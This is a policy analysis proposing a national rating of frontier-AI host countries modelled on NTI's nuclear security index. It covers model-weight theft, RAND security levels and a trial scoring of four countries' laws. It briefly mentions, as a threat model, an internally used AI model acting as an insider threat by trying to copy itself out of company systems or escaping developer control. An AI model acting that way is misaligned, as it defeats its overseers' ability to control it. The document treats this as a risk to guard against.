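NTI's 1-kilogram threshold works partly because plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 2012. The obvious AI counterpart is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer calculations. If the compute needed halved every year, after four years a developer could build an equally dangerous model with a sixteenth of the compute, and the model would fall below a fixed threshold. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no compute threshold.

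A better test is whether a country has a frontier developer. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for deciding which governments should join the core discussions at AI summits. Its possible criteria include national AI capabilities and jurisdiction over the organisations that build the most advanced systems. It names 16 potential members, counting the European Union, but several would qualify for their expertise or regulation rather than for having a leading developer.

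The number of host countries is smaller. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies on severe risks. Eight are American, and the others are in the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Adding China, whose developers are not on the list, and France, home of Mistral, brings the total to seven. Whoever runs the index would still have to decide how close to the frontier a developer must be for its country to count, and should revisit that decision for every edition.

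NTI assigns material to the country that stores it. That rule would work badly for AI, since a developer can keep copies of a model in several countries and rarely says where. It makes more sense to hold each government responsible for the developers subject to its laws. Some companies would then count for two countries. Google DeepMind, for example, is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company, so both governments can regulate it.

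Ranks would not be very informative with only seven countries, because moving up one place means passing a sixth of the others, even if the scores differ by a single point. NTI also rescales category scores between the lowest and highest, so a country's score can change when another country leaves the list. For example, raw scores of 40, 60, 70 and 90 become 0, 40, 60 and 100. If the weakest country lost its only frontier developer and left the list, the next two would fall from 40 to 0 and from 60 to 33, even though neither had changed its rules. An AI rating should publish tiers or unscaled scores instead.

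### What should countries without developers be rated on?

NTI's support ranking exists because smugglers could operate almost anywhere. Countries that don't host frontier AI developers matter for a similar reason, since thieves could run a stolen AI model almost anywhere with enough computing power. But most of the 154 places in NTI's ranking would have little to do with frontier AI, so a low score for them would mean little.

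A shorter list of countries would be more useful. It could cover those that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, and those with very large data centres. The index could rate each country on whether data centres must know who their largest customers are, whether stealing a model is a serious crime, and whether the government shares warnings with other countries. The Netherlands and Taiwan could each score well or badly on these measures, and the policies behind their scores would affect everyone else.

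Velasco and colleagues propose a second track at the summits for a wider group of countries, which would cover how AI can serve the public interest. That subject is a good reason to invite a government to a meeting, but it includes little that a rating of catastrophic risk could measure.

### Separate scores for theft and for dangerous operation

The index's separation of theft from sabotage carries over well to AI. One score could cover the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other could cover dangerous operation, including loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people can't stop it. Separate scores would be useful because a company can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it could have excellent defences against hackers and still release a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon.

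The line between the two is less clear than in nuclear security because an AI model, unlike plutonium, can take actions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Limits on how much data can leave a network protect against both a thief and such a model. Some questions would therefore belong in both scores, as questions on staff vetting do in NTI's rankings.

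Some developers let anyone download their models' parameters, which leaves nothing to steal. If a theft score copied NTI's treatment of stocks, a country could improve its score by having its developers publish all their parameters, much as Hungary left the materials ranking by shipping out its uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publishing the parameters of a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction would irreversibly make it available to terrorists, and may be a greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A rating should therefore treat publication as a question of dangerous operation. It could cover who must assess a model before a developer releases its parameters, and whether anyone can block the release.

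### Copies, and why no country can prove it has given them up

Getting the nuclear material is the main obstacle for a group trying to build a bomb without a government's resources, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025). The most important thing NTI's first two categories measure is how hard governments have made that material to get.

Model parameters are much harder to confine. The files can run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. SecurityWeek, covering research on the subject, reported that a skilled attacker could copy the files without altering them, so nobody would notice the theft. NTI gives points for inventories and material balance areas because a missing kilogram shows up in the records, but an inventory of parameters would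 look the same before and after a theft. The useful counterpart is a record of who opened the files and how much data left the building.

A country also couldn't prove that it had given up an AI model. When Ukraine gave up its highly enriched uranium, other governments could confirm that the material had gone to Russia. A developer can delete a model in front of witnesses, but they can't know whether another copy exists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes a related point about the IAEA, whose inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. An AI version of the agency would need a substitute for this physical evidence, which is what makes the IAEA's findings believable.

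The departure of ten countries from NTI's materials ranking is the clearest success in the index's records, however much or little the index contributed to it. An AI rating could never report anything comparable. It could still give credit for rules that limit how many copies of a model a developer keeps and how many people can reach them, but such rules are a measure of governance. To measure a country's exposure, the rating would have to use rougher facts, such as how many frontier developers the country has and how capable their models are.

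Even those facts may be incomplete. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the most capable and dangerous models are probably ones that companies use only internally, including test versions that researchers build without safeguards. Outsiders can estimate a country's plutonium from the history of its reactors, but they have no similar way to count models that a company has never announced. A rating should therefore cover whether the law requires developers to report these models to the government.

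### What counts as good protection for model parameters?

NTI could rely on decades of work by governments when it wrote its first questions. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) traces the IAEA's guidance on physical protection back to March 1972. The agency published an expanded version as INFCIRC/225 in 1975 and revised it in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2010. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) calls the guidance the internationally recognised benchmark. Critics could dispute NTI's weights, but NTI did not have to invent the idea that a site needs guards, access controls and a defined threat.

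AI has no such agreed document. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, has published a summary under the same title. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

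| RAND level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations, though RAND claims only that this is plausible |

These levels resemble the design basis threat in nuclear regulation, since both define security in terms of the attacker. A rating could therefore cover whether a government has officially specified which attackers a frontier developer must be able to withstand, and whether the rule gets stricter as models become more dangerous. NTI already asks the first question about nuclear sites.

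RAND has since extended the approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which describes five further security levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model, and 44 ways to attack those insights. They are harder to protect than a file of parameters because they may be in source code, a chat message or an engineer's head, and a short conversation may be enough to pass one on. The report mainly recommends letting each person know only what their job requires. At the two highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, some of which would need government help and years of preparation.

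A thief who learned how to train a model would not need to steal it, so a rating that covered only the security of model parameters would overstate how well a country is protected against theft. Nuclear security has no good parallel, because knowing how to build a bomb is of little use without nuclear material.

Other work has focused on Security Level 5, the highest level of protection for parameters. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes an American national effort to reach it. Work has also begun on a detailed standard, starting with the buildings and hardware that developers would have to plan years ahead to have the protection ready by 2028 or 2029.

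Actual security appears to be well below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published after several incidents in spring 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. In April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. They could use the model, which is less serious than taking its parameters, but the incident is an example of the insider and supplier risks that level 3 is supposed to cover. According to the article, Anthropic has also adopted some measures associated with level 4, so a single level doesn't fully describe a company's security.

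The pledges, company plans and voluntary controls for AI security lack the standing of INFCIRC/225. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), sixteen developers pledged in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt security measures for model parameters, but each could decide what the pledge required. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* criticises company plans for having few details and no accountability. It quotes Anthropic's standard, which covers most attackers but not state programmes that specifically target the company. NIST, the American standards agency, has been preparing voluntary security controls for AI systems.

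Experts also disagree about what security should aim to achieve. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls security against a superpower implausible and proposes aiming to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that attackers have large advantages, since they need to succeed only once and a state can spend enormous sums, but he still thinks protecting model parameters is a good target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights deserve protection.

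Until governments settle this dispute, awarding more points for level 5 than for level 4 would mean taking a side. NTI does the same when it scores a country's choice of fuel cycle. An AI rating could avoid some of the problem by scoring whether a government has set any required level and had someone independent test it. That would show whether a country has a policy but not whether the policy is strict enough, so the required level should appear next to the score.

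### Public rules when private companies hold the hazard

NTI's yes-or-no questions suit AI law fairly well because most laws are public, and two researchers should usually agree on whether a law requires developers to report incidents. The World Internet Conference has shown that a team can answer such questions for 24 countries. Its researchers record the document, date and publisher behind each answer. They accept a rule as evidence of implementation only if a record shows someone enforcing or using it.

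The harder problem is that the detailed commitments are often not in the law. Private operators run many nuclear plants, but they need a licence before they can load fuel, and the licence sets out what they must do. A company can generally train an AI model without a licence, and much of what it does about catastrophic risk follows from its own policies. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored a set of governance documents on how seriously they dealt with different risks. Even the best-covered subject, alignment and control, averaged 1.04, barely above the threshold for mentioning it. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on that subject, and only Google DeepMind's framework matched it.

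A rating based on national law would therefore miss many of the strongest commitments, but it should still leave them out because companies can withdraw them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of AI companies, urges Anthropic to reverse a policy change that retreated from earlier commitments to pause development. A government should get credit for a safeguard only if the law would still require it after a company changed its policy. Readers who want to know what companies promise can use a company rating alongside the national one.

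Private ownership also changes who should check the draft scores. NTI asks governments because they license the sites and often guard the material. An AI ministry may know less about a developer's security than the developer does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included a 34-question survey for companies on subjects such as whistleblowing and testing models before release. A national rating could let developers correct factual errors about how a rule works in practice. It would need to publish the corrections, because developers have an interest in making their regulator look competent, since a poor score could lead to tougher regulation.

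Governments' refusals to respond would also damage an AI rating more than they damage the NTI Index. In 2023, 23 of 49 governments did not reply to NTI, without undermining the rankings. If three of seven AI host countries refused, including the United States and China, the rating would rely on public documents for most of the world's frontier developers.

### How often would it have to come out?

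NTI published its last two editions 38 months apart. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. If the faster rate continued, the growth between two editions would be:

2^(38 ÷ 4) ≈ 720 times

At the slower rate, growth between editions would be about 27 times. Progress on benchmarks doesn't translate directly into danger, and nobody knows how long either rate will last. But even at the slower rate, by the time the next edition came out, a government's score would be based on models far weaker than those its developers were using. With annual editions, growth at the faster rate would still be large, at 8 times.

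The AI Regulation Map updates its scores every month with an automated research system. Its creator, who has no policy background and designed most of the method with the help of Anthropic's Claude, asks experts to look for mistakes. Automation makes frequent updates practical across 196 countries, but an error about one law could appear in every update until somebody caught it. In an index of about seven countries, people could check every change. Such an index could sensibly publish a full edition each year and a quick correction whenever a host country passed, repealed or suspended an important rule.

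An AI rating would need to rescore past years even more than NTI does, but the results would be less informative. A question about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would have made little sense in 2022, and giving every country a zero for that year would make later scores look like progress. It would help to keep a small set of questions that never change, such as whether there is an independent regulator, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a dangerous model. The rating could report the trend on those questions separately and change the rest as often as the technology requires.

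### Would AI summits give the rating a deadline?

AI summits could serve as deadlines for a rating, as the Nuclear Security Summits did for the first three editions of NTI's index. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute has already timed a rating this way, issuing a scorecard of AI governance in October 2023, just before the first summit.

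Velasco and colleagues describe how governments in Seoul got companies to promise to present their plans for managing severe risks at the next summit, in Paris. The researchers recommend annual summits, with technical and ministerial meetings in between to check on earlier promises. Releasing a rating at one of those meetings would be even better than releasing it at the summit, because officials would still have time to act on it.

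AI summits can change subject. The Paris meeting added topics such as culture and the future of work, and Velasco and colleagues warn that attention could drift away from the most advanced systems. Summits can also end, and removals of nuclear material largely stopped after the nuclear summits did. A new rating should use the AI summits while they last but set its own fixed date, so that it doesn't depend on whether a host is interested in safety.

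### The case against rating AI host countries

A rating could make people feel safer than they are. The Global Index for AI Safety covers such things as institutions, research and international participation, so a country can do well on it without any evidence about how its AI systems behave. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* reported the result as a national success, and a reader could easily take the headline to mean that AI in Saudi Arabia is unusually safe. Months before the pandemic, NTI's health index ranked the United States first, and it had far better data on hospitals and laboratories than anyone has on internal AI models.

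Omitting total scores, as the World Internet Conference does, and calling the result a rating of government preparation would lead to fewer misleading headlines. Journalists could still write them by counting each country's top marks. A stronger safeguard would be to keep a country out of the top tier for security unless independent testers have tried to steal a model and the government has published how many developers passed. Few countries, perhaps none, would qualify at first, which would accurately reflect how little outsiders know.

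Critics could also say that the rating would reward paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* draws on research into the nuclear industry to argue that AI rules should encourage real engagement with new risks rather than superficial adherence to fixed procedures. A government might gain points by requiring developers to publish safety documents that they already publish. Officials would then have spent scarce time on a law that changed nothing, and companies would have learned to write their safety documents to score well on the index.

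This objection is harder to answer for AI than for nuclear security. People broadly agree on how to guard a vault, so a nuclear rule usually at least calls for the right kind of measure. An AI rule may require the wrong procedure. Scoring enforcement helps, but a regulator can enforce a useless rule. The compilers would have to drop questions quickly when evidence showed that a measure didn't work, even if governments had just changed their laws to earn the points.

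The most serious objection is that a rating would have little influence on the United States and China. Most leading developers are based there, and each country worries that restraint would let the other get ahead. NTI's index did not stop Russia from making more weapons material or the Trump administration from weakening the nuclear regulator, even though neither decision involved a race as intense as the one in AI. International institutions would be little help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that even the IAEA depends on the UN Security Council for enforcement, and the council's five permanent members can block action against themselves or their allies.

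Supporters of a rating can reply that it could be useful without influencing presidents. In the United States, it could give members of Congress and state legislators a comparison with other countries' rules. American companies also sell their models abroad, so rules in Britain, South Korea or the European Union can affect how the companies behave. The smaller host countries are more like the governments that rankings seem to influence most, whose officials regularly meet their foreign counterparts and care about their opinion. All three routes are plausible but slow, and the last affects only a small share of the world's frontier AI.

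It is reasonable to try rating countries alongside companies, even if the chance of influencing the US or Chinese government is small. Company ratings do have advantages. The Future of Life Institute published them in December 2025 and July 2026, a faster pace than any national index built on NTI's model, and a company can change its practices without waiting for a legislature. But a company that accepts costly safeguards can lose ground to one that doesn't, and only governments can impose the same duty on both. A national rating would also cost relatively little, since it would cover about seven countries and rely on public documents.

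## What would a trial scoring of AI host countries show today?

A small trial can expose problems in a design before anyone builds a full index. This one scores the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France on eight yes-or-no questions, using the rules in force in early December 2026. It only illustrates the method. Eight questions are far too few to rate the four countries, and a real index would also let governments and developers correct the draft.

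Each of the first six questions asks whether the law requires a particular safeguard. A country gets a yes only if the law is binding, in force, valid nationwide and specifically about AI. The last condition follows NTI's strict treatment of general laws. American state laws don't count in the first round, but EU law counts for France. The last two questions ask whether the country has an independent regulator with inspection powers and whether it has a public body that publishes its own tests of AI models.

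### Federal pledges and state laws in the United States

No federal law requires any of the six safeguards. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorise agencies to require a licence or approval before a release.

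Outsiders have had trouble judging even the voluntary framework. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released a coalition letter urging Trump to make it public (ARI, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to assess it, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

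The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

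The United States gets its only point for publishing evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published its own tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

Three states have gone much further than Washington, though only California's law is already in force.

| State law | In force from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audits | Maximum penalty |
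|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. They must also regularly send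 the state summaries of any assessments of risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents from retaliation for reporting dangers.

Some of these duties are weaker than a plain yes suggests. California requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased model parameters and to follow that description, but sets no minimum level of protection. Theft of the parameters is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a stolen model that the thief hasn't used yet.

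New York's amended law has the same limit on reporting thefts, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But New York is also setting up an office that can write rules, which California's law doesn't provide. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer will have to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send the report to the state. Under the White House accord, auditors report to the company's own board, according to Mascellino.

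These laws may not last. Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### What EU law requires in France

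France gets four yes answers, all from the EU AI Act of 2024. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

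The fifth is for the regulator. On the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. These powers let it demand documents, test a model itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer.

The AI Office's independence is debatable because the Commission also promotes the European AI industry. The US Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a separate agency to avoid that kind of conflict. France gets the point because the Commission doesn't answer to the French government or to any developer, but a stricter compiler could withhold it.

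The Act does not require outside audits. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to independent external evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but France's Mistral has signed. The Act also leaves out most models that a company uses only internally, because its duties mainly apply to models on the market. California's law is stronger on internal use.

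### China has inspectors, and Britain has testers

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They require developers to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. China gets a point for this, although the assessments deal largely with unlawful content, and it might lose the point if the question were limited to catastrophic risk.

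Chinese regulators can inspect AI services and make developers explain their training data and algorithms. But the lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, belongs to the state and the Communist Party, so it isn't independent. These rules don't cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China, and they don't protect employees who report dangers. China's cybersecurity laws require companies to guard against data theft, but they get no points here because they are general laws.

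The United Kingdom has no law specifically about frontier AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

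A proposal earns no points, but Britain could gain two by writing the compact's provisions on incidents and independent checks into its own law. It now has one point, for the AI Security Institute, a government body that has published tests of leading models since 2024. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it has no power to inspect a company that refuses.

### The trial scores

In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. A question mark means that public sources leave real doubt about the answer.

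| Question | United States | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require risk assessment before release? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it require protection of model parameters? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it require outside audits? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it require incident reporting? | 0 | 0? | 0 | 1 |
| Does it protect whistleblowers? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does it cover models used only inside the company? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
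| Is there an independent regulator with inspection powers? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1? |
| Does a public body publish its own model evaluations? | 1 | 0? | 1 | 0? |
| Points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Score out of 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

Each question has the same weight, so a score is the share of yes answers. For France, that is:

100 × (5 ÷ 8) = 62.5

France comes first, and China, Britain and the United States tie for second. The three tied countries are very different, so a reader would learn more from the rows than from the totals. China has regulators who can demand information from a developer, Britain has government scientists who can test a model well, and the United States has state laws that the trial has left out so far.

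France's lead is also weak evidence about the French government, since Germany or Ireland would get the same five points under EU law. Because the Act applies to models sold in the EU, American developers also have to meet many of its requirements, but the United States gets no credit for them.

### How the positions move when the design changes

The next table changes one choice at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

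| Change | United States | China | United Kingdom | France | Effect on positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | France first, the others tied |
| Count voluntary commitments | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75 | The tie breaks, with the US second and China last |
| Count state law as national | 75 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | The US overtakes France |
| Add exposure | 10.1 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 69.6 | The UK moves into second place alone |
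| Double the weight of the regulator | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 66.7 | None |

**Voluntary commitments.** This version excludes companies' own policies by counting a pledge only if most of a country's leading developers made it to a government. The promises made in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks and protect model parameters cover the leading American developers and Google DeepMind, so the United States and the United Kingdom gain two points each. The accord gives the United States a third point, for outside audits, and France gains a point for outside audits because Mistral signed the code of practice. China gains nothing because Zhipu was the only leading Chinese developer to sign in Seoul.

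Part of the American gain is credit given early, because the companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. If the compilers waited for proof that the companies had hired them, the United States would score 37.5 and tie with Britain. Google promised the White House that it would hire an auditor, but its AI division is based in London, so Britain could claim the point as well.

California's SB 53, a state law, gives the United States five yes answers, on risk assessment, model parameters, incidents, whistleblowers and internal models. Counting it moves the country from joint last to first. There is a good argument for doing so, since several leading developers have their headquarters in California. But the federal government could override the law, and a country's score arguably shouldn't depend on a law its national government is trying to remove.

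The American lead over France also depends on counting a company's own security plan as protection for model parameters. If the scoring required a standard set in law, the United States would drop to 62.5 and tie with France. The Illinois audit requirement would raise the American score to 87.5 in 2028 if the state laws survive.

**Exposure.** This version gives exposure a weight of 19 percent, the same as NTI used for quantities and sites in its 2023 materials ranking. A country gets 100 for having one leading developer, 50 for two to four, and 0 for five or more. The bands are arbitrary, but they put Britain (Google DeepMind) and France (Mistral) at 100 and the United States and China at 0. Britain's score becomes:

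(0.81 × 12.5) + (0.19 × 100) = 29.1

Britain moves ahead of China and the United States even though it has added no AI law. Readers could easily mistake this for praise of British regulation, which is a good reason to publish exposure separately.

Doubling the weight of the regulator question makes it worth 22.2 points out of 100, more than twice what NTI's question on an independent nuclear regulator was worth in 2023. The ranking doesn't change, because only France has the point and it was already first. The extra weight would matter if the compilers also counted California's law, because France and the United States would then tie at 66.7.

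The choice of which laws to count therefore matters much more than the weights in this trial, partly because there are so few questions. Each answer is worth 12.5 points, so one new law could change a country's score by more than the record 10-point fall that NTI reported for the United States in 2026.

### Answers that public sources do not settle

China's answer on incidents is the hardest to score. The Interim Measures require developers to report illegal content to the authorities, and separate rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Neither clearly covers a model that escapes its developer's control. Chinese officials could explain how they interpret these rules during the data confirmation stage.

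It is also unclear which organisations count as public bodies that publish evaluations. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of dangerous capabilities in many models, but it also develops its own models. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, set up in 2025, has joined tests with its foreign counterparts, but that isn't quite the same as publishing its own evaluations.

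The most generous answers to the doubtful questions would give China 37.5 and France 75. The strictest answers would leave China at 12.5 and reduce France to 50. France would still come first among national scores either way, but China could be alone in second place or tied for last.

A country's score can depend as much on how a question is worded as on the facts. The regulator question requires both independence and inspection powers, so China gets no points for having inspectors. Splitting it into two questions would give France 6 out of 9, China 2, and the United States and Britain 1 each. China would then be second with 22.2 points. A full index should split questions like this, because a combined question doesn't show which half a country failed.

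The rule against general laws has a similar effect. British employment law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, which would probably cover many warnings about AI. Counting that law would double Britain's score to 25. China's cybersecurity laws could earn it points for incident reporting and for protecting model parameters. NTI's stricter approach is easier to apply consistently, but it understates how much protection people have in countries that rely on general law.

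Even careful researchers can get a published law wrong. Levi and colleagues, writing in July 2026, put New York's threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people killed or seriously injured. According to DWT's account of the amendments signed in March, the threshold is more than 50, the same as California's. The higher figure probably comes from the earlier version of the law. The answers for France, China and Britain could be out of date in the same way, because they rely on the main legal texts as governments adopted them between 2023 and 2025. A published index would need a lawyer in each country to check for later amendments and guidance.

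Enforcement is even harder to check. California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks out of its public records. Its emergency services office will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. These totals should show whether developers are reporting anything, but probably not whether a particular company has hidden an incident.

### What evaluators inside the companies would add

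Some of the closest outside scrutiny of frontier developers comes from private agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

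*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

None of this changes the trial scores, because no law requires these arrangements and, if voluntary commitments count, the United States already gets its point for outside audits from the accord. But evaluators who can study unreleased models and talk to the people building them may learn far more than an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own procedures, and both get the same point on a yes-or-no question.

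At national level, all four countries fail the question about models used only inside the company. Embedded evaluators could help most with this question, by reporting whether such models exist, how capable they are, and whether staff follow the safety rules. That would be much closer to testing a nuclear plant's security with a mock attack than to reading its licence.

Unlike bank examiners, METR depends on the consent of the company it examines, Anthropic, and has no legal authority to order it to fix anything. Evaluators who are good at measuring what a model can do may also know little about whether a foreign intelligence service could copy its parameters.

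Coverage is uneven too. Six companies signed the accord, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. An index that scored the United States on its two most open developers would overstate how open the others are.

It would be better to list these arrangements next to the national score. For each developer, the list could show how many outsiders have access, whether they can see internal models, and who can delay or redact their reports. It would need frequent updates, because a company could end an agreement between editions. Outside audits will become harder to withdraw in 2028, when Illinois will require large developers to have an auditor, though they can choose which one.
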